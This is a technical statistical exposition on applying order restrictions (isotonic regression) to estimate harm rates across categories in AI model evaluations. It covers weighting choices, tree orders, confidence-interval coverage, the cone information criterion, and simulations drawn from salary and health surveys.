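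Small categories gain most from the order restriction. Suppose the true rates in two categories are 8% and 12%, in the assumed order. With 25 responses per category, the restriction cuts the mean squared error by about 21%. With 400 per category, the reduction is less than 3%, because the direct estimates are almost always in the right order already.

The restriction can still help if the evaluator has the order backwards, so that the category assumed to be lower has the 12% rate. With 25 responses per category, it cuts the mean squared error by about 18%. With 400, however, the mean squared error more than doubles. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rises from 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, because the estimator nearly always gives both categories a value near 10%.

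A rate of 10% is right for the two categories combined but wrong for each one. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, prove more generally that for yes/no outcomes, isotonic regression becomes calibrated as the sample grows, even if the assumed order is false. This means that about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% turn out positive. That is enough for a forecaster who needs correct averages, but the estimate for any one category can still be wrong.

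### Yes/no data with few harmful responses

Normal errors are a rough approximation for 25 responses at a 10% harm rate, where only 2.5 harmful responses are expected, but exact binomial calculations give similar answers. If both true rates are 10%, the average reduction in mean squared error across the two categories is still exactly 25%, with a reduction of about 33% for the lower-ranked category and 17% for the higher-ranked one.

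Binomial errors are skewed, so two direct estimates tend to be far apart when at least one is unusually high. If they are also out of order, pooling lowers the first category's estimate, which was too high, and raises the second's.

The break-even gap barely changes. When the true rates are 13.5% and 6.5%, a 7-point reversal of the assumed order, the exact average mean squared error of the order-restricted estimates is about 2% below that of the direct estimates.

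Skewness can reduce accuracy more in other settings. In *Some Unified Results on Isotonic Regression Estimators of Order Restricted Parameters*, Garg and Misra (2022) study two ordered categories under many error distributions. They prove that equal-weight pooling never increases the lower category's mean squared error when the order is true and the errors are symmetric, bell-shaped and equally spread. But with strongly skewed exponential errors, applying isotonic regression to the usual best estimates may fail to improve them. The binomial figures above are therefore reassuring only for rates and samples like those in the example.

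### Longer simple orders

The two-category result extends to any number of categories in a single ranking. Lee (1981) proved in *The Quadratic Loss of Isotonic Regression Under Normality* that the order-restricted estimate for every category has a smaller mean squared error than the direct estimate. This is stronger than a reduction in total error, because the total can fall even when the error for one category rises.

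*Stochastic Reduction of Loss in Estimating Normal Means by Isotonic Regression* (Kelly, 1989) strengthens the result from average squared errors to the whole distribution of errors. For any threshold, such as 5 percentage points, the order-restricted estimate is at least as likely as the direct one to fall within that distance of the truth. A fixed-width interval therefore contains the true rate at least as often when centred on the order-restricted estimate.

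Both results require a true order, independent normal errors and suitable weights. *Order restricted inference for comparing the cumulative incidence of a competing risk* (2008) restates Kelly's result with the weights written out. Each category's precision weight is one divided by the variance of its direct estimate, so better-measured categories have more influence.

The possible gain grows with the number of categories. If $D$ categories have equal true rates and equal variances, a standard result puts the total mean squared error at

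$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1D\Big),$$

compared with $D\sigma^2$ for the direct estimates. For two categories this gives $1.5\sigma^2$, or $0.75\sigma^2$ each, as before. The average reduction is 54% for five categories and 77% for 14.

Those are best cases, because real categories rarely have identical rates. Shang (2026), in *On the Instance-Specific Sharp Rates for Constrained Least Squares Estimators*, shows how the total error depends on the true rates when the order is correct. For each category, Shang finds the longest run of neighbours, first upwards and then downwards, whose true rates are close enough to average together usefully. A run of $k$ categories qualifies if the rates at its two ends differ by no more than $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, which is the standard error of an average over $k$ categories. If the two runs for category $i$ have lengths $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$,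 the total mean squared error is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big(\frac1{k_i^+}+\frac1{k_i^-}\Big).$$

The sum is small when the runs are long. If every category differs from its neighbours by more than $\sigma$, all the runs have length one and using the order improves the estimates little. For rates that rise in equal steps of size $\delta$, the error per category relative to $\sigma^2$ grows roughly as $(\delta/\sigma)^{2/3}$, once the steps are large enough to affect the error.

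When harm rates are near 10%, $\sigma$ is 6 percentage points with 25 responses per category and 1.5 points with 400. If neighbouring tiers differ by 2 points, an order restriction can therefore help a lot with 25 responses per category but only a little with 400. The constants in Shang's bounds are too loose to predict the error of a particular evaluation.

### Traffic weights and precision weights

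For AI traffic, the survey estimator weights each category by its share of conversations. This weighting can cause large errors when an evaluator deliberately oversamples a rare category.

Suppose two categories both have a true harm rate of 10%. The first accounts for 10% of traffic and has 400 graded responses, while the second accounts for 90% and has 25. The evaluator assumes that the first category's rate is no higher than the second's, which is true because the rates are equal.

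Suppose the grader finds 40 harmful responses out of 400 in the first category and one out of 25 in the second, so the direct estimates are 10% and 4%. These are out of order, so the estimator pools them. Traffic weights give 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.6%. Precision weights, approximated here by sample sizes, give 41 harmful responses in 425, or 9.6%. With traffic weights, the 25 responses from the second category affect the pooled estimate more than the 400 from the first.

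The next table gives the root mean squared error over repeated samples, in percentage points, using the normal approximation.

| Category | Direct estimate | Traffic weights | Precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 10% of traffic, 400 responses | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Second: 90% of traffic, 25 responses | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

Even when the assumed order is correct, traffic weights make the first category's error more than two and a half times as large and bias its estimate by an average of −2.2 points. Precision weights leave the first category's error almost unchanged and reduce the second's by more than a quarter.

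Evaluations that oversample rare, risky prompts face this problem. These prompts will often rank above ordinary ones in the assumed order instead of below them. The errors in the table then stay the same, but the bias for the rare category becomes positive, so the evaluation overstates that category's harm rate.

Garg and Misra give a condition that explains the table. With independent normal errors and a true order, pooling never increases the lower category's mean squared error if that category's direct estimate makes up at least as large a share of the pooled value as it would under precision weights. In the example, the first category's share is 94% under precision weights but 10% under traffic weights.

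The condition leaves some room for error. Extending their calculation shows that the first category is safe as long as the other category's share is at most twice its share under precision weights. Here that limit is about 12%, but traffic weights give the other category 90%.

Pooling can also make estimates worse when the two categories' errors are correlated. Errors can be correlated if an evaluator samples users and grades several conversations from each, because one user's conversations may fall into both categories. Garg and Misra show that any ordinary weighted pooling makes the lower category's estimate worse if the correlation exceeds the ratio of that category's standard error to the other's. If those standard errors are 1.5 and 6 points, a correlation above 0.25 is enough. If they are equal, the ratio is 1, which no correlation can exceed.

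Precision weights require evaluators to estimate the variances, and a category with no harmful responses has an estimated variance of zero, which would give it infinite weight. Weighting by the number of graded responses avoids this problem. It approximates precision weighting well when the rates are similar, which is also when pooling happens most.

If selection chances vary within a category, the evaluator can use the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed sampling weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example of 20 flagged conversations with weight 5 and 15 unflagged ones with weight 50, the effective size is 850²/38,000, or about 19, although the evaluator graded 35 conversations.

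Precision weights, unlike traffic weights, can also change the estimated overall harm rate for traffic. In the example with 40 harmful responses in 400 and one in 25, the direct estimates give an overall rate of 4.6%, but the precision-weighted estimates give 9.6%. An evaluator who wants an overall rate that doesn't depend on the assumed order can calculate it from the direct estimates, but the category rates in the table will then no longer average to it when weighted by traffic.

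### Tree orders and other partial orders

Lee's guarantee for simple orders does not hold for every partial order, even with precision weights. The best-known failure involves the control, which is the lowest category in a tree order. Lee (1988), in *Quadratic Loss of Order Restricted Estimators for Treatment Means with a Control*, studied a control group and $k$ treatment groups with normal errors, weighting each group by its sample size. For large $k$, the restriction increases the mean squared error of the control's estimate.

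This happens because the control's order-restricted estimate is the lowest average the estimator can get by combining the control with any set of other categories. With many categories, some will have low direct estimates by chance, and these lower the control's estimate, while categories with high direct estimates never raise it.

Suppose there are 20 other categories, all with the same true rate and sample size as the control. With normal errors, the three lowest direct estimates fall below the true rate by a combined $4.4\sigma$ or so on average. Averaging them with the control's direct estimate gives a value that is about $1.1\sigma$ too low on average, and the control's order-restricted estimate can't be higher than that value. Its squared bias is therefore at least $1.2\sigma^2$, which exceeds the direct estimate's mean squared error of $\sigma^2$.

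The problem is just as visible in yes/no data. If each of the 21 categories has a true harm rate of 10% and 25 graded responses, then by the same argument with binomial counts, the control's estimate averages 4.2% or less. An evaluator who used harmless prompts as the control would greatly understate how often the model responds to them harmfully.

Chaudhuri and Perlman (2005), in *Biases of the maximum likelihood and Cohen-Sackrowitz estimators for the tree-order model*, report that the bias of the maximum likelihood estimate for the control can grow without limit as categories are added. With many categories, the estimates for the others are nearly unbiased in most cases. The Cohen-Sackrowitz estimator keeps the control's bias bounded but biases the other estimates more often.

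A simple remedy is to keep the control's direct estimate and raise any lower estimate to match it. This is equivalent to giving the control infinite weight in the least-squares problem. The limit derived above for two categories shows that this never increases another category's mean squared error if the order is true, the errors are independent and normal, and the control's direct estimate is at least as precise as that category's. Evaluators can usually meet the last condition because harmless prompts are easy to collect.

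*Properties of Likelihood Inference for Order Restricted Models* finds maximum-likelihood methods satisfactory for simple orders but prone to unintuitive behaviour for several others, including tree orders and umbrella orders, in which the means rise to a peak and then fall. *Testing Against Tree Ordered Alternatives in One-way ANOVA* (2025) cites Lee's result as a reason to build tests from pairwise differences between sample means instead.

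Better estimators can restore the gains for some partial orders. Hwang and Peddada (1994) prove in *Confidence Interval Estimation Subject to Order Restrictions* that intervals centred on improved estimates outperform the standard ones for tree, umbrella and several other orders, provided the errors are uncorrelated. They also construct new intervals for correlated errors. The failures they report concern scale parameters, which describe a distribution's spread, whereas a harm rate is a mean.

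These results do not guarantee accuracy for every block or grid order that an evaluator might prefer. A block order with one category in the lower block and many in the upper block is a tree order, so it has the same problem. The risk is probably greatest for a category that the order places directly below or directly above many categories that it does not rank against each other.

### Large samples and ties

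The results so far assume normal errors with known variances. Oliva and colleagues instead derive large-sample results from the random selection of units, for any order that an irreducible matrix can express. If the true rates follow the assumed order, the order-restricted estimates are consistent. The probability of choosing a pooling incompatible with the limiting rates shrinks at least as fast as one over the sample size.

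In the earlier example with true rates of 5% and 10%, grading 400 responses per category instead of 25 cuts the chance of a reversal from about 17% to less than 0.5%. The restriction then has almost no effect, so the order-restricted estimates share the good properties of the direct ones.

Their main theorem shows that, in large samples, the error of an estimate divided by its estimated standard error is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean equal to a bias term. The bias vanishes if every inequality in the order is strict, but it may remain if some categories have equal true rates.

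In the two-category calculation, the bias at a tie is $0.28\sigma$ at any sample size. In percentage points, it shrinks from 1.7 with 25 responses per category to 0.4 with 400, so the estimate is still consistent. But the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the bias never becomes small relative to it.

Order restriction makes confidence intervals miss the true rate more often on one side than the other. Suppose the two true rates are equal, and the evaluator computes the standard error from the combined data when the categories are pooled and from each category's own data when they are not. The nominal 95% interval for the lower-ranked category then contains the true rate 95% of the time, but it lies entirely below the true rate in 3.7% of samples and entirely above it in 1.3%. An interval that misses is therefore almost three times as likely to understate the harm rate as to overstate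 it.

If the true rates differ by one standard error of the difference, overall coverage is still about 94%, but it is only 83% in the samples where the estimator pools the categories. Park, Kalbfleisch and Taylor (2014), in *Confidence Intervals Under Order Restrictions*, find that for any number of normal means, intervals based on large-sample approximations, likelihood-ratio tests and bootstraps all perform poorly when some of the true means are close together. An order restriction improves the point estimates most under these same conditions.

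The assumptions behind the large-sample theorem also fit small categories poorly. Oliva and colleagues assume that the number of categories is fixed, that each category's sample grows in proportion to the total, and that the basic survey estimates are approximately normal. The first assumption fails if an evaluator splits the data into more categories as the budget grows, and the estimate for a category with one or two harmful responses is far from normal.

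The theorem also requires the order to hold for the limiting rates that the population's rates approach as it grows. The rates among the recorded responses may depart slightly from that order. Suppose a model has the same 10% tendency to respond harmfully in two categories, each with 200 recorded responses. The true rate among each 200 will typically differ from 10% by about 2 points, so the two rates will usually be unequal and will often violate the assumed order. The case for the restriction is therefore weaker for an evaluator who cares about the exact set of recorded responses than for one who cares about the model's general behaviour.

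Finally, the theorem requires the chance of sampling any two responses together to stay above some positive minimum. An evaluator who grades at most one conversation per user breaks this condition, because two conversations from the same user can never both be sampled. The sample must also stay a fixed fraction of the population as both grow, but human graders can read only a tiny and often shrinking fraction of a popular chatbot's traffic.

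## Simulations and survey applications where the ordering is accepted

Large-sample results don't show how well the estimator works with only 20 or 5 responses per category. Simulations can help answer this because researchers create an artificial population and so know every true mean. They then draw thousands of samples and measure how far the estimates are from those means. Mary Meyer, who developed the cone projection algorithm, is an author of every study described below, so results from independent researchers would strengthen the evidence.

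### A grid of 24 categories

Oliva and colleagues simulated a population with 24 categories in a grid of six rows and four columns. The underlying mean for row $x_1$ and column $x_2$ was

$$\mu(x_1,x_2)=\sqrt{1+\frac{4x_1}{6}}+\frac{4\,e^{0.5+2x_2/4}}{1+e^{0.5+2x_2/4}} .$$

The underlying means rose along both variables, from about 4.2 in one corner to 5.9 in the opposite one, and neighbouring categories differed by 0.15 to 0.35. Each category had 400 units, and each unit's value was its category's underlying mean plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because of the noise, the categories' actual averages followed the order only approximately.

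Each sample contained 480 of the 9,600 units, or about 20 per category. The researchers divided the population into four equal strata and sampled between 2.5% and 7.5% of each, so units had unequal chances of selection. They drew 10,000 samples and, for each one, computed direct estimates, estimates that assume an order along the rows only, and estimates that assume an order along both rows and columns. They then repeated the simulation with twice as much noise.

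The table gives the weighted mean squared error, which weights each category's squared error by the category's size. The categories here are the same size, so this is a plain average.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Direct estimates | Order on one variable | Order on both variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0593 | 0.0362 (39% lower) | 0.0298 (50% lower) |
| 2 | 0.2384 | 0.1175 (51% lower) | 0.0832 (65% lower) |

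With direct estimates, halving the mean squared error would take about twice the sample, and cutting it by 65% would take almost three times the sample. The second ordered variable helped because the underlying means rose along both variables.

Doubling the noise roughly quadrupled the error of the direct estimates. Cutting the sample to a quarter, or about five units per category, would do the same, so the comparison indicates what would happen in smaller categories. The error of the order-restricted estimates rose less, by a factor of 3.2 with one ordered variable and 2.8 with two. With more noise, the direct estimates violate the order more often, so the order-restricted estimator pools more categories and averages over more units.

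Results would probably be worse for real categories with five responses, because the simulated categories still had about 20 units each and normally distributed values.

More noise also made the true means less orderly. A calculation from the formula suggests that about three of the 38 pairs of neighbouring categories would be out of order in the population at the higher noise level, compared with an expected number of about 0.2 at the lower level. The restriction therefore still helped when small parts of the assumed order were probably false, as the two-category calculation predicts for small reversals.

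At a 10% harm rate, a single yes/no response has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Scaling the simulated noise to match gives gaps between neighbouring categories of roughly 5 to 10 points at the lower noise level and 2 to 5 points at the higher one. Harm rates that all lie near 10% would have gaps closer to those in the noisier case, where the restriction helped more.

### Variance estimates and coverage in the simulation

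The order-restricted estimates varied less from sample to sample than the direct ones. The simple formula that treats the observed pools as fixed overestimated the variance of the order-restricted estimates on average. The usual formula for the direct estimates underestimated their variance.

The simple formula overstated the variance even though it leaves out the uncertainty about which categories to pool. The two-category calculation shows how this can happen. If the true rates are equal, the estimator pools the categories in half of all samples, where the formula gives $0.5\sigma^2$. It gives $\sigma^2$ in the other half, so the average is $0.75\sigma^2$. The true variance is about $0.67\sigma^2$, because setting negative gaps to zero makes the estimates less variable even in the samples with no pooling. The formula can still understate the error in a particular sample, because it leaves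 out the bias that pooling adds.

In the published version of the study, *Estimation and inference of domain means subject to qualitative constraints*, the 95% intervals for both kinds of estimate contained the true mean somewhat less than 95% of the time, though apparently not below 88%, despite the high variance estimates. Coverage was similar for both at the lower noise level and slightly better for the order-restricted estimates at the higher level.

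The researchers also tried the jackknife with 10, 20 and 30 groups, assuming an order on both variables. It overstated the variance of both kinds of estimate. Using more groups increased the variance estimates and the coverage. Doubling the sample to 960 brought coverage closer to 95%.

### Eight units per category

In a later simulation, Liao and colleagues used smaller categories and the mixture covariance, which averages over the possible poolings. They created 50 categories, one for each of ten job ranks in each of five locations. They assumed that log salaries rise with rank within each location and are higher at every rank in two of the locations than in the other three. They drew 1,000 samples of 400 units, an average of eight per category, with fewer in the higher ranks.

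Intervals around the direct estimates covered the true mean poorly in the higher ranks. The Fay–Herriot estimator, a standard survey method, fits a regression across categories and pulls the direct estimates towards its predictions. Its intervals were much shorter than the direct ones and covered the true mean more often, but their coverage was close to 95% only in the five lower ranks, which had larger samples. The order-restricted intervals had good coverage at all ranks and were consistently shorter than the direct ones.

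This comparison may make the direct estimates look better than they are, because the researchers could calculate coverage for them only from samples with at least one unit in the category. The order-restricted method also had an advantage, because the assumed order was true.

### Testing for a rise

An evaluator may want to know whether harm rates rise across ordered categories. The ANOVA F test, the usual test for differences among several means, covers differences in any direction. Xu and Meyer developed a test for survey data that is only for differences in the assumed direction. Its null hypothesis is that all the true means are equal, and its alternative is that they follow the assumed order and at least two of them differ.

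Let $Q_0$ be the squared distance from the direct estimates to the closest set of equal means, and let $Q_1$ be the distance to the closest set that respects the order. The test statistic is

$$T=\frac{Q_0-Q_1}{Q_0}.$$

$T$ measures how much of the variation between categories the assumed order can account for, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distances $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are both weighted by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. When the categories' errors are independent, this means weighting each category by its precision. In the five-tier example of user vulnerability, with sample sizes as approximate weights, $Q_0$ is about 2,923 and $Q_1$ is about 207, so $T$ is 0.93.

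The evaluator judges whether a value of $T$ is unusually high by comparing it with the distribution of $T$ when the true means are equal. To estimate this distribution, the evaluator runs the same kind of simulation as for the mixture covariance, but with equal true means, and counts the binding constraints in each run. Each count corresponds to a known beta distribution for $T$. The estimate is the average of these distributions, weighted by how often each count occurred.

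Xu and Meyer tested the method on 12 categories in a simple order, with 10,000 samples for each setting. In one population all the means were equal. In two others the means rose along an S-shaped curve, by about 0.28 and 0.40 from the lowest category to the highest, while individual values had a standard deviation of 1. For harm rates near 10%, those rises correspond to roughly 8 and 12 percentage points. The next table shows how often each test rejected equal means at the 5% level. Each cell lists the one-sided test first and the F test second.

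| Sample size | Average per category | Means equal (false alarms) | Smaller rise | Larger rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 5.3% / 7.5% | 32% / 16% | 51% / 27% |
| 400 | 33 | 4.0% / 6.6% | 48% / 24% | 73% / 46% |
| 1,200 | 100 | 5.4% / 5.9% | 90% / 71% | 99% / 97% |
| 1,600 | 133 | 4.9% / 5.8% | 96% / 86% | 99.9% / 99.6% |

With 17 or 33 units per category, the one-sided test detected the smaller rise about twice as often as the F test and gave fewer false alarms. But it still missed that rise in about half of the samples with 33 units per category, so failing to detect a rise with samples of this size is weak evidence that there is none. More noise weakened both tests. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the one-sided test detected the smaller rise in 27% of samples of 400, and the F test in 13%.

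The results were similar for a block order with four blocks of three categories. With samples of 200, the one-sided test detected the smaller set of differences 36% of the time, compared with 18% for the F test.

The test did less well on a grid of 20 categories, where the researchers assumed an order along only one of the two variables. With 20 units per category, the one-sided test gave false alarms in 10% of samples, twice the intended rate, while the F test gave them in 8%. With 40 units per category, the one-sided test's rate fell to 5.9%. Xu and Meyer warn that small categories make the covariance estimate unreliable, which can undermine the test.

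The method also needs a fair number of categories. Both distances in $T$ use the same covariance matrix, so multiplying every variance by four would leave $T$ unchanged. If the direct estimates are all in the assumed order, $Q_1$ is zero and $T$ equals 1, whether the estimates differ by 0.1 points or by 10. With three equally precise categories and no true differences, the estimates fall in the assumed order by chance in one sample out of six, so a test based on $T$ can't have a 5% false alarm rate. With four categories the chance is one in 24, or 4.2%, and the test rejects equal means almost only when all four estimates are in order. An evaluator with three or four severity tiers would need a test that compares the gaps with the noise directly.

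### Father's education and salary

Xu and Meyer applied their test to the 2019 National Survey of College Graduates, a large US government survey, to see whether graduates earn more if their fathers had more education. They compared people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, who studied the same field and who graduated around the same time. Each of the five graduation cohorts had between 1,813 and 5,259 people, divided into 36 categories by field and father's education.

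The one-sided test gave a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the means were equal) of 0.02 or less in all five cohorts, while the F test gave one below 0.05 in only one cohort. Liao and Meyer repeated the tests for graduates with master's degrees, whom they also separated by region. For those who graduated in 2016 or 2017, the p-value was 0.003 with the one-sided test and 0.417 with the F test. In three of the six pairs of graduation years, the F test could not be run because at least one category was empty.

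The p-values are lower partly because the test assumes the direction of the effect. Xu and Meyer reason that if a father's education affects salary, the effect must be positive, and the test gains power by excluding other patterns. An evaluator who chose the direction after looking at the data would get too many false positives.

The test can give a significant result even when part of the assumed order is wrong. Suppose true harm rates rise in steps of one percentage point from 1% to 10% across ten categories, then fall to 9% and 8% in the last two. If all the categories' rates are estimated with equal precision, $T$ approaches 0.98 as the samples grow, because the assumed order accounts for nearly all the variation. The test would almost always reject equal rates, even though the order is wrong for the last three categories. A significant result therefore supports the claim that rates broadly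 rise, but doesn't justify forcing every pair of categories into order.

### Salary surveys

In a simulation, researchers can check how often order-restricted intervals contain the true means, but only for populations whose shape they chose. Real survey data avoid that limitation, but the true means are unknown, so researchers can show that the intervals are shorter but not that they contain the truth as often as they should. An AI evaluator with a fully graded benchmark could avoid both problems by drawing many small samples from it and comparing the estimates with the full results.

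Oliva and colleagues applied their estimator to the 2015 round of the graduate survey. They divided 76,389 people with earnings into 252 categories by field of study, time since their highest degree, whether they had a postgraduate degree and whether they supervised others. They assumed that earnings rise over the first seven periods since graduation but made no assumption about the last two, when many people have retired. They ranked two groups of fields and left two broad fields unranked because they cover too many subjects for any ranking to be reasonable.

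In the vast majority of categories, the order-restricted estimate had a smaller standard error than the direct estimate, by as much as a factor of seven. In a few categories, its standard error was larger. In one of these, the estimator pooled two neighbouring categories with large samples, and the researchers say that the reversal of the assumed order in the direct estimates may have been real. In another, it pooled two very small categories, so the estimate was still based on very few people.

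Liao and Meyer used the 2019 round to estimate average log salaries for 30,368 people in 675 categories, which contained between 1 and 491 people each. Every region had 75 categories, defined by field, type of degree and year of graduation. They reported the average length of the 95% intervals in three regions.

| Region | Direct estimates | Order-restricted estimates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
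| Northeast | 0.477 | 0.353 | 26% |
| Pacific (largest samples) | 0.338 | 0.301 | 11% |
| East South Central (smallest samples) | 0.488 | 0.444 | 9% |

These lengths are on a logarithmic scale. In the Northeast, a typical direct interval runs from about 21% below the estimated salary to 27% above it, and a typical order-restricted interval from 16% below to 19% above.

The small gain in the Pacific region makes sense, because most of its direct estimates were already in order. The result for East South Central is more surprising, since theory and simulation both suggest that small categories gain most. One likely reason is that the direct intervals there were too short. A category with one or two people gives little information about how much salaries vary, so its estimated standard error can be far too small. In the simulation with eight units per category, the direct intervals covered the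 truth poorly in such categories. If the same happened in East South Central, the 9% reduction understates the benefit, but the survey data can't confirm this.

In the same survey, the direct estimate of log salary for people who received PhDs in mathematics or computer science between 2000 and 2004 was far below the order-restricted one. The restriction raised the estimate because the researchers assumed that this group earns at least as much as people with lower degrees and people with newer PhDs. Liao and Meyer note that the direct interval probably misses the true value if those assumptions hold. The order-restricted estimate is wrong, however, if the group was paid less.

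### Health surveys

The cholesterol data have even smaller categories. Liao and Meyer used 1,933 adults aged 21 to 45 from the 2009–2010 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Splitting them only by year of age gives 25 categories of 54 to 99 people each. Adding four levels of waist size relative to height and four levels of income gives 400 categories, which average 4.8 people each and include 16 that are empty.

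The researchers assumed that average cholesterol rises with age and with waist size, but they did not rank the income levels. For 24-year-olds in the second waist and income groups, the estimate was 163 mg/dL, with a 95% interval of 148 to 178 and a standard error of 7.7. Cholesterol readings among US adults have a standard deviation of roughly 40 mg/dL, so five readings without the assumed order would give a standard error of about 18. By that rough comparison, assuming the order improved precision about as much as adding 20 people to the category.

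Liao and Meyer conclude that, without the order, the samples are too small for valid estimates unless the analyst adds a statistical model. The order makes estimates possible, but no larger sample from these 400 categories is available to check them.

The yes/no version of this example, which counts total cholesterol above 200 mg/dL as high, is the closest match to harm rates. It has 160 categories of about ten people each.

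The order-restricted fit used about 34 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of separate pools, so each estimate used data from about 50 people on average instead of ten. The order-restricted intervals tended to be shorter than the direct ones. The one-sided test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the shares are constant.

High cholesterol is much more common than most harms in AI evaluations. The deviance (a measure of model fit) that Liao and Meyer report implies that about 30% of participants had it. At that rate, a category of ten people would contain no cases about 3% of the time, whereas a category of ten responses with a harm rate of 3% would contain no harmful ones 74% of the time. Most direct estimates of the harm rate would then be zero, and a pool of 50 responses would contain only about 1.5 harmful ones on average.

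## What happens when the ordering is wrong, and whether the data reveal it

In most of those simulations the assumed order was true or nearly true, and in the health surveys biology made it plausible. Orders among AI prompt categories have less support, so an evaluator needs to know how much a false order would distort the estimates and whether the graded responses would show that the order is false. In *Survey estimators of domain means under shape restrictions*, Oliva Avilés asks how to tell whether a reversal in the sample reflects a real reversal in the population or only chance.

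### The cone information criterion

Oliva and colleagues proposed the cone information criterion for this purpose. The evaluator calculates a score for the direct estimates and another for the order-restricted ones, and keeps the set with the lower score. For the order-restricted estimates the score is

$$\mathrm{CIC}(\tilde\theta)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\,(\hat\theta_d-\tilde\theta_d)^2+2\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\,\widehat{\operatorname{cov}}(\tilde\theta_d,\hat\theta_d),$$

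where $w_d$ is the category's estimated share of the population.

The first sum is the misfit, the squared distance between the two sets of estimates. The second measures complexity, or how closely each final estimate follows the random error in its own category's data. A direct estimate follows that error completely, so its covariance term is its variance. A pooled estimate averages over several categories, so the error in any one affects it less.

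The misfit plus twice the covariance estimates how far, on average, the final estimates would be from the direct estimates in a fresh sample drawn the same way. Misfit alone would be too low because the evaluator fitted the final estimates to the same sample used to measure it, and the covariance term corrects for this.

In the earlier example of five vulnerability tiers, the direct estimates have no misfit and a complexity term of 15.3, in squared percentage points, so their score is 15.3. The order-restricted estimates have a misfit of 0.6 and a complexity term of 8.6, so their score is 9.2. A lower score is better, so imposing the order is better by this criterion.

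Direct estimates fit the sample exactly, so order-restricted estimates can score lower only by being less complex. A lower score means that the sample's departures from the assumed order were small compared with the noise, which is weaker than evidence that the order is true.

Suppose two equally weighted categories have direct estimates that each have standard error $\sigma$ and are out of order by $r$. The criterion equals $2\sigma^2$ for the direct estimates. Pooling halves the complexity term to $\sigma^2$ but adds a misfit of $r^2/4$, so the criterion rejects the order only if $r$ exceeds $2\sigma$, or about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. For harm rates near 10%, this threshold is 12 percentage points with 25 responses per category and 3 points with 400.

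Oliva and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the chance that the criterion rejects the order shrinks to zero if the limiting rates rise strictly from each category to the next, and approaches one if those rates break the order anywhere.

Their theorem does not cover ties. When two true rates are equal, a reversal of more than 1.4 standard errors occurs in about 8% of samples, however large the samples are, so the criterion rejects a true order equally often. This mistake matters little because the direct estimates are still valid. In their simulations with one tie, the criterion rejected the order in 2% to 13% of samples, with no steady decline as the samples grew.

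The evaluator can make such rejections rarer by replacing the 2 in the complexity term with a larger constant $C$. With two categories, the criterion then rejects the order only when the reversal exceeds $\sqrt{C}$ standard errors of the difference. Oliva and colleagues note that their large-sample result holds for any positive $C$, but they don't settle which value is best.

Raising $C$ also lets larger real reversals pass. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, describe a similar problem with regression methods that set coefficients to exactly zero if they appear not to matter. They prove that if such a method reliably finds the true zeros in large samples, its worst-case error grows without limit. Picking correctly in large samples therefore doesn't guarantee small errors at any particular sample size.

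### Simulations with a false order

Oliva and colleagues simulated four categories of equal size, in which individual values had a standard deviation of 3. In the false-order version, the assumed order placed the fourth category highest, but its true mean was 0.2 below the third's. For harm rates near 10%, that corresponds to a reversal of about 2 percentage points.

The researchers drew 10,000 samples for each setting. They compared the criterion with a Wald test, which rejects the order at the 5% level if the misfit is too large for the estimated precision. They also tried an adaptive estimator, which uses the direct estimates when the criterion rejects the order and the order-restricted ones otherwise. The table gives errors as multiples of the direct estimates' mean squared error.

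| Sample / population | Criterion rejects a true order | Criterion rejects the false order | Wald test rejects the false order | Order-restricted error, false order | Adaptive error, false order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 10,000 | 6% | 12% | 4% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 / 10,000 | 2% | 13% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 / 10,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 39% | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 4,000 / 40,000 | 0.04% | 62% | 42% | 1.40 | 1.14 |
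| 8,000 / 40,000 | 0% | 96% | 89% | 2.71 | 1.04 |

With 200 units (about 50 per category), the false order reduced the error by 29%, about as much as the true order (28%). With 8,000 units, the false order nearly tripled the error, but the criterion almost always rejected it at that sample size.

The jump between 1,000 and 2,000 units is too steep for sample size alone to explain. Each population was itself generated at random, so its actual reversal could differ from the intended one. In a population of 10,000, chance would typically shift a 2-point reversal by almost a point.

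The adaptive estimator limits the damage from a false order but loses some of the benefit of a true one. With 200 units and a true order, its error was 0.80 times that of the direct estimates, compared with 0.72 for the order-restricted estimates. With 2,000 units and the false order, its error was lower than that of the order-restricted estimates but still 13% higher than that of the direct estimates.

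Sampling in clusters made the criterion less reliable. The researchers divided the population into 100 clusters and sampled whole clusters, much as an evaluator might pick a few users and grade all their conversations. With two clusters, or 200 units, the criterion rejected the false order in 28% of samples and a true order in 19%, so a rejection was weak evidence that the order was false. The researchers couldn't run the Wald test on these samples because the estimated covariance matrix had no inverse. With 20 clusters, the criterion rejected the false order in 70% of samples and the true one in 0.5%. Under the false order with 20 clusters, the order-restricted estimates had 1.91 times the error of the direct estimates, and the adaptive estimates had 1.23 times.

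Larger reversals were easier to detect, but two clusters were still too few to detect them reliably. At a reversal equivalent to 8 percentage points, the criterion rejected the order in only 51% of the samples with two clusters, but in all of those with 20.

### The cost of an all-or-nothing switch

The two-category calculation shows when the adaptive estimator does worst. The next table assumes normal errors, equal sample sizes and harm rates near 10%, and again gives errors as multiples of the direct estimates' mean squared error.

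| True reversal, in standard errors of the difference | Points, with 25 responses each | Points, with 400 responses each | Criterion rejects the order | Order-restricted error | Adaptive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 18% | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| 0.84 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 28% | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 34% | 1.12 | 1.20 |
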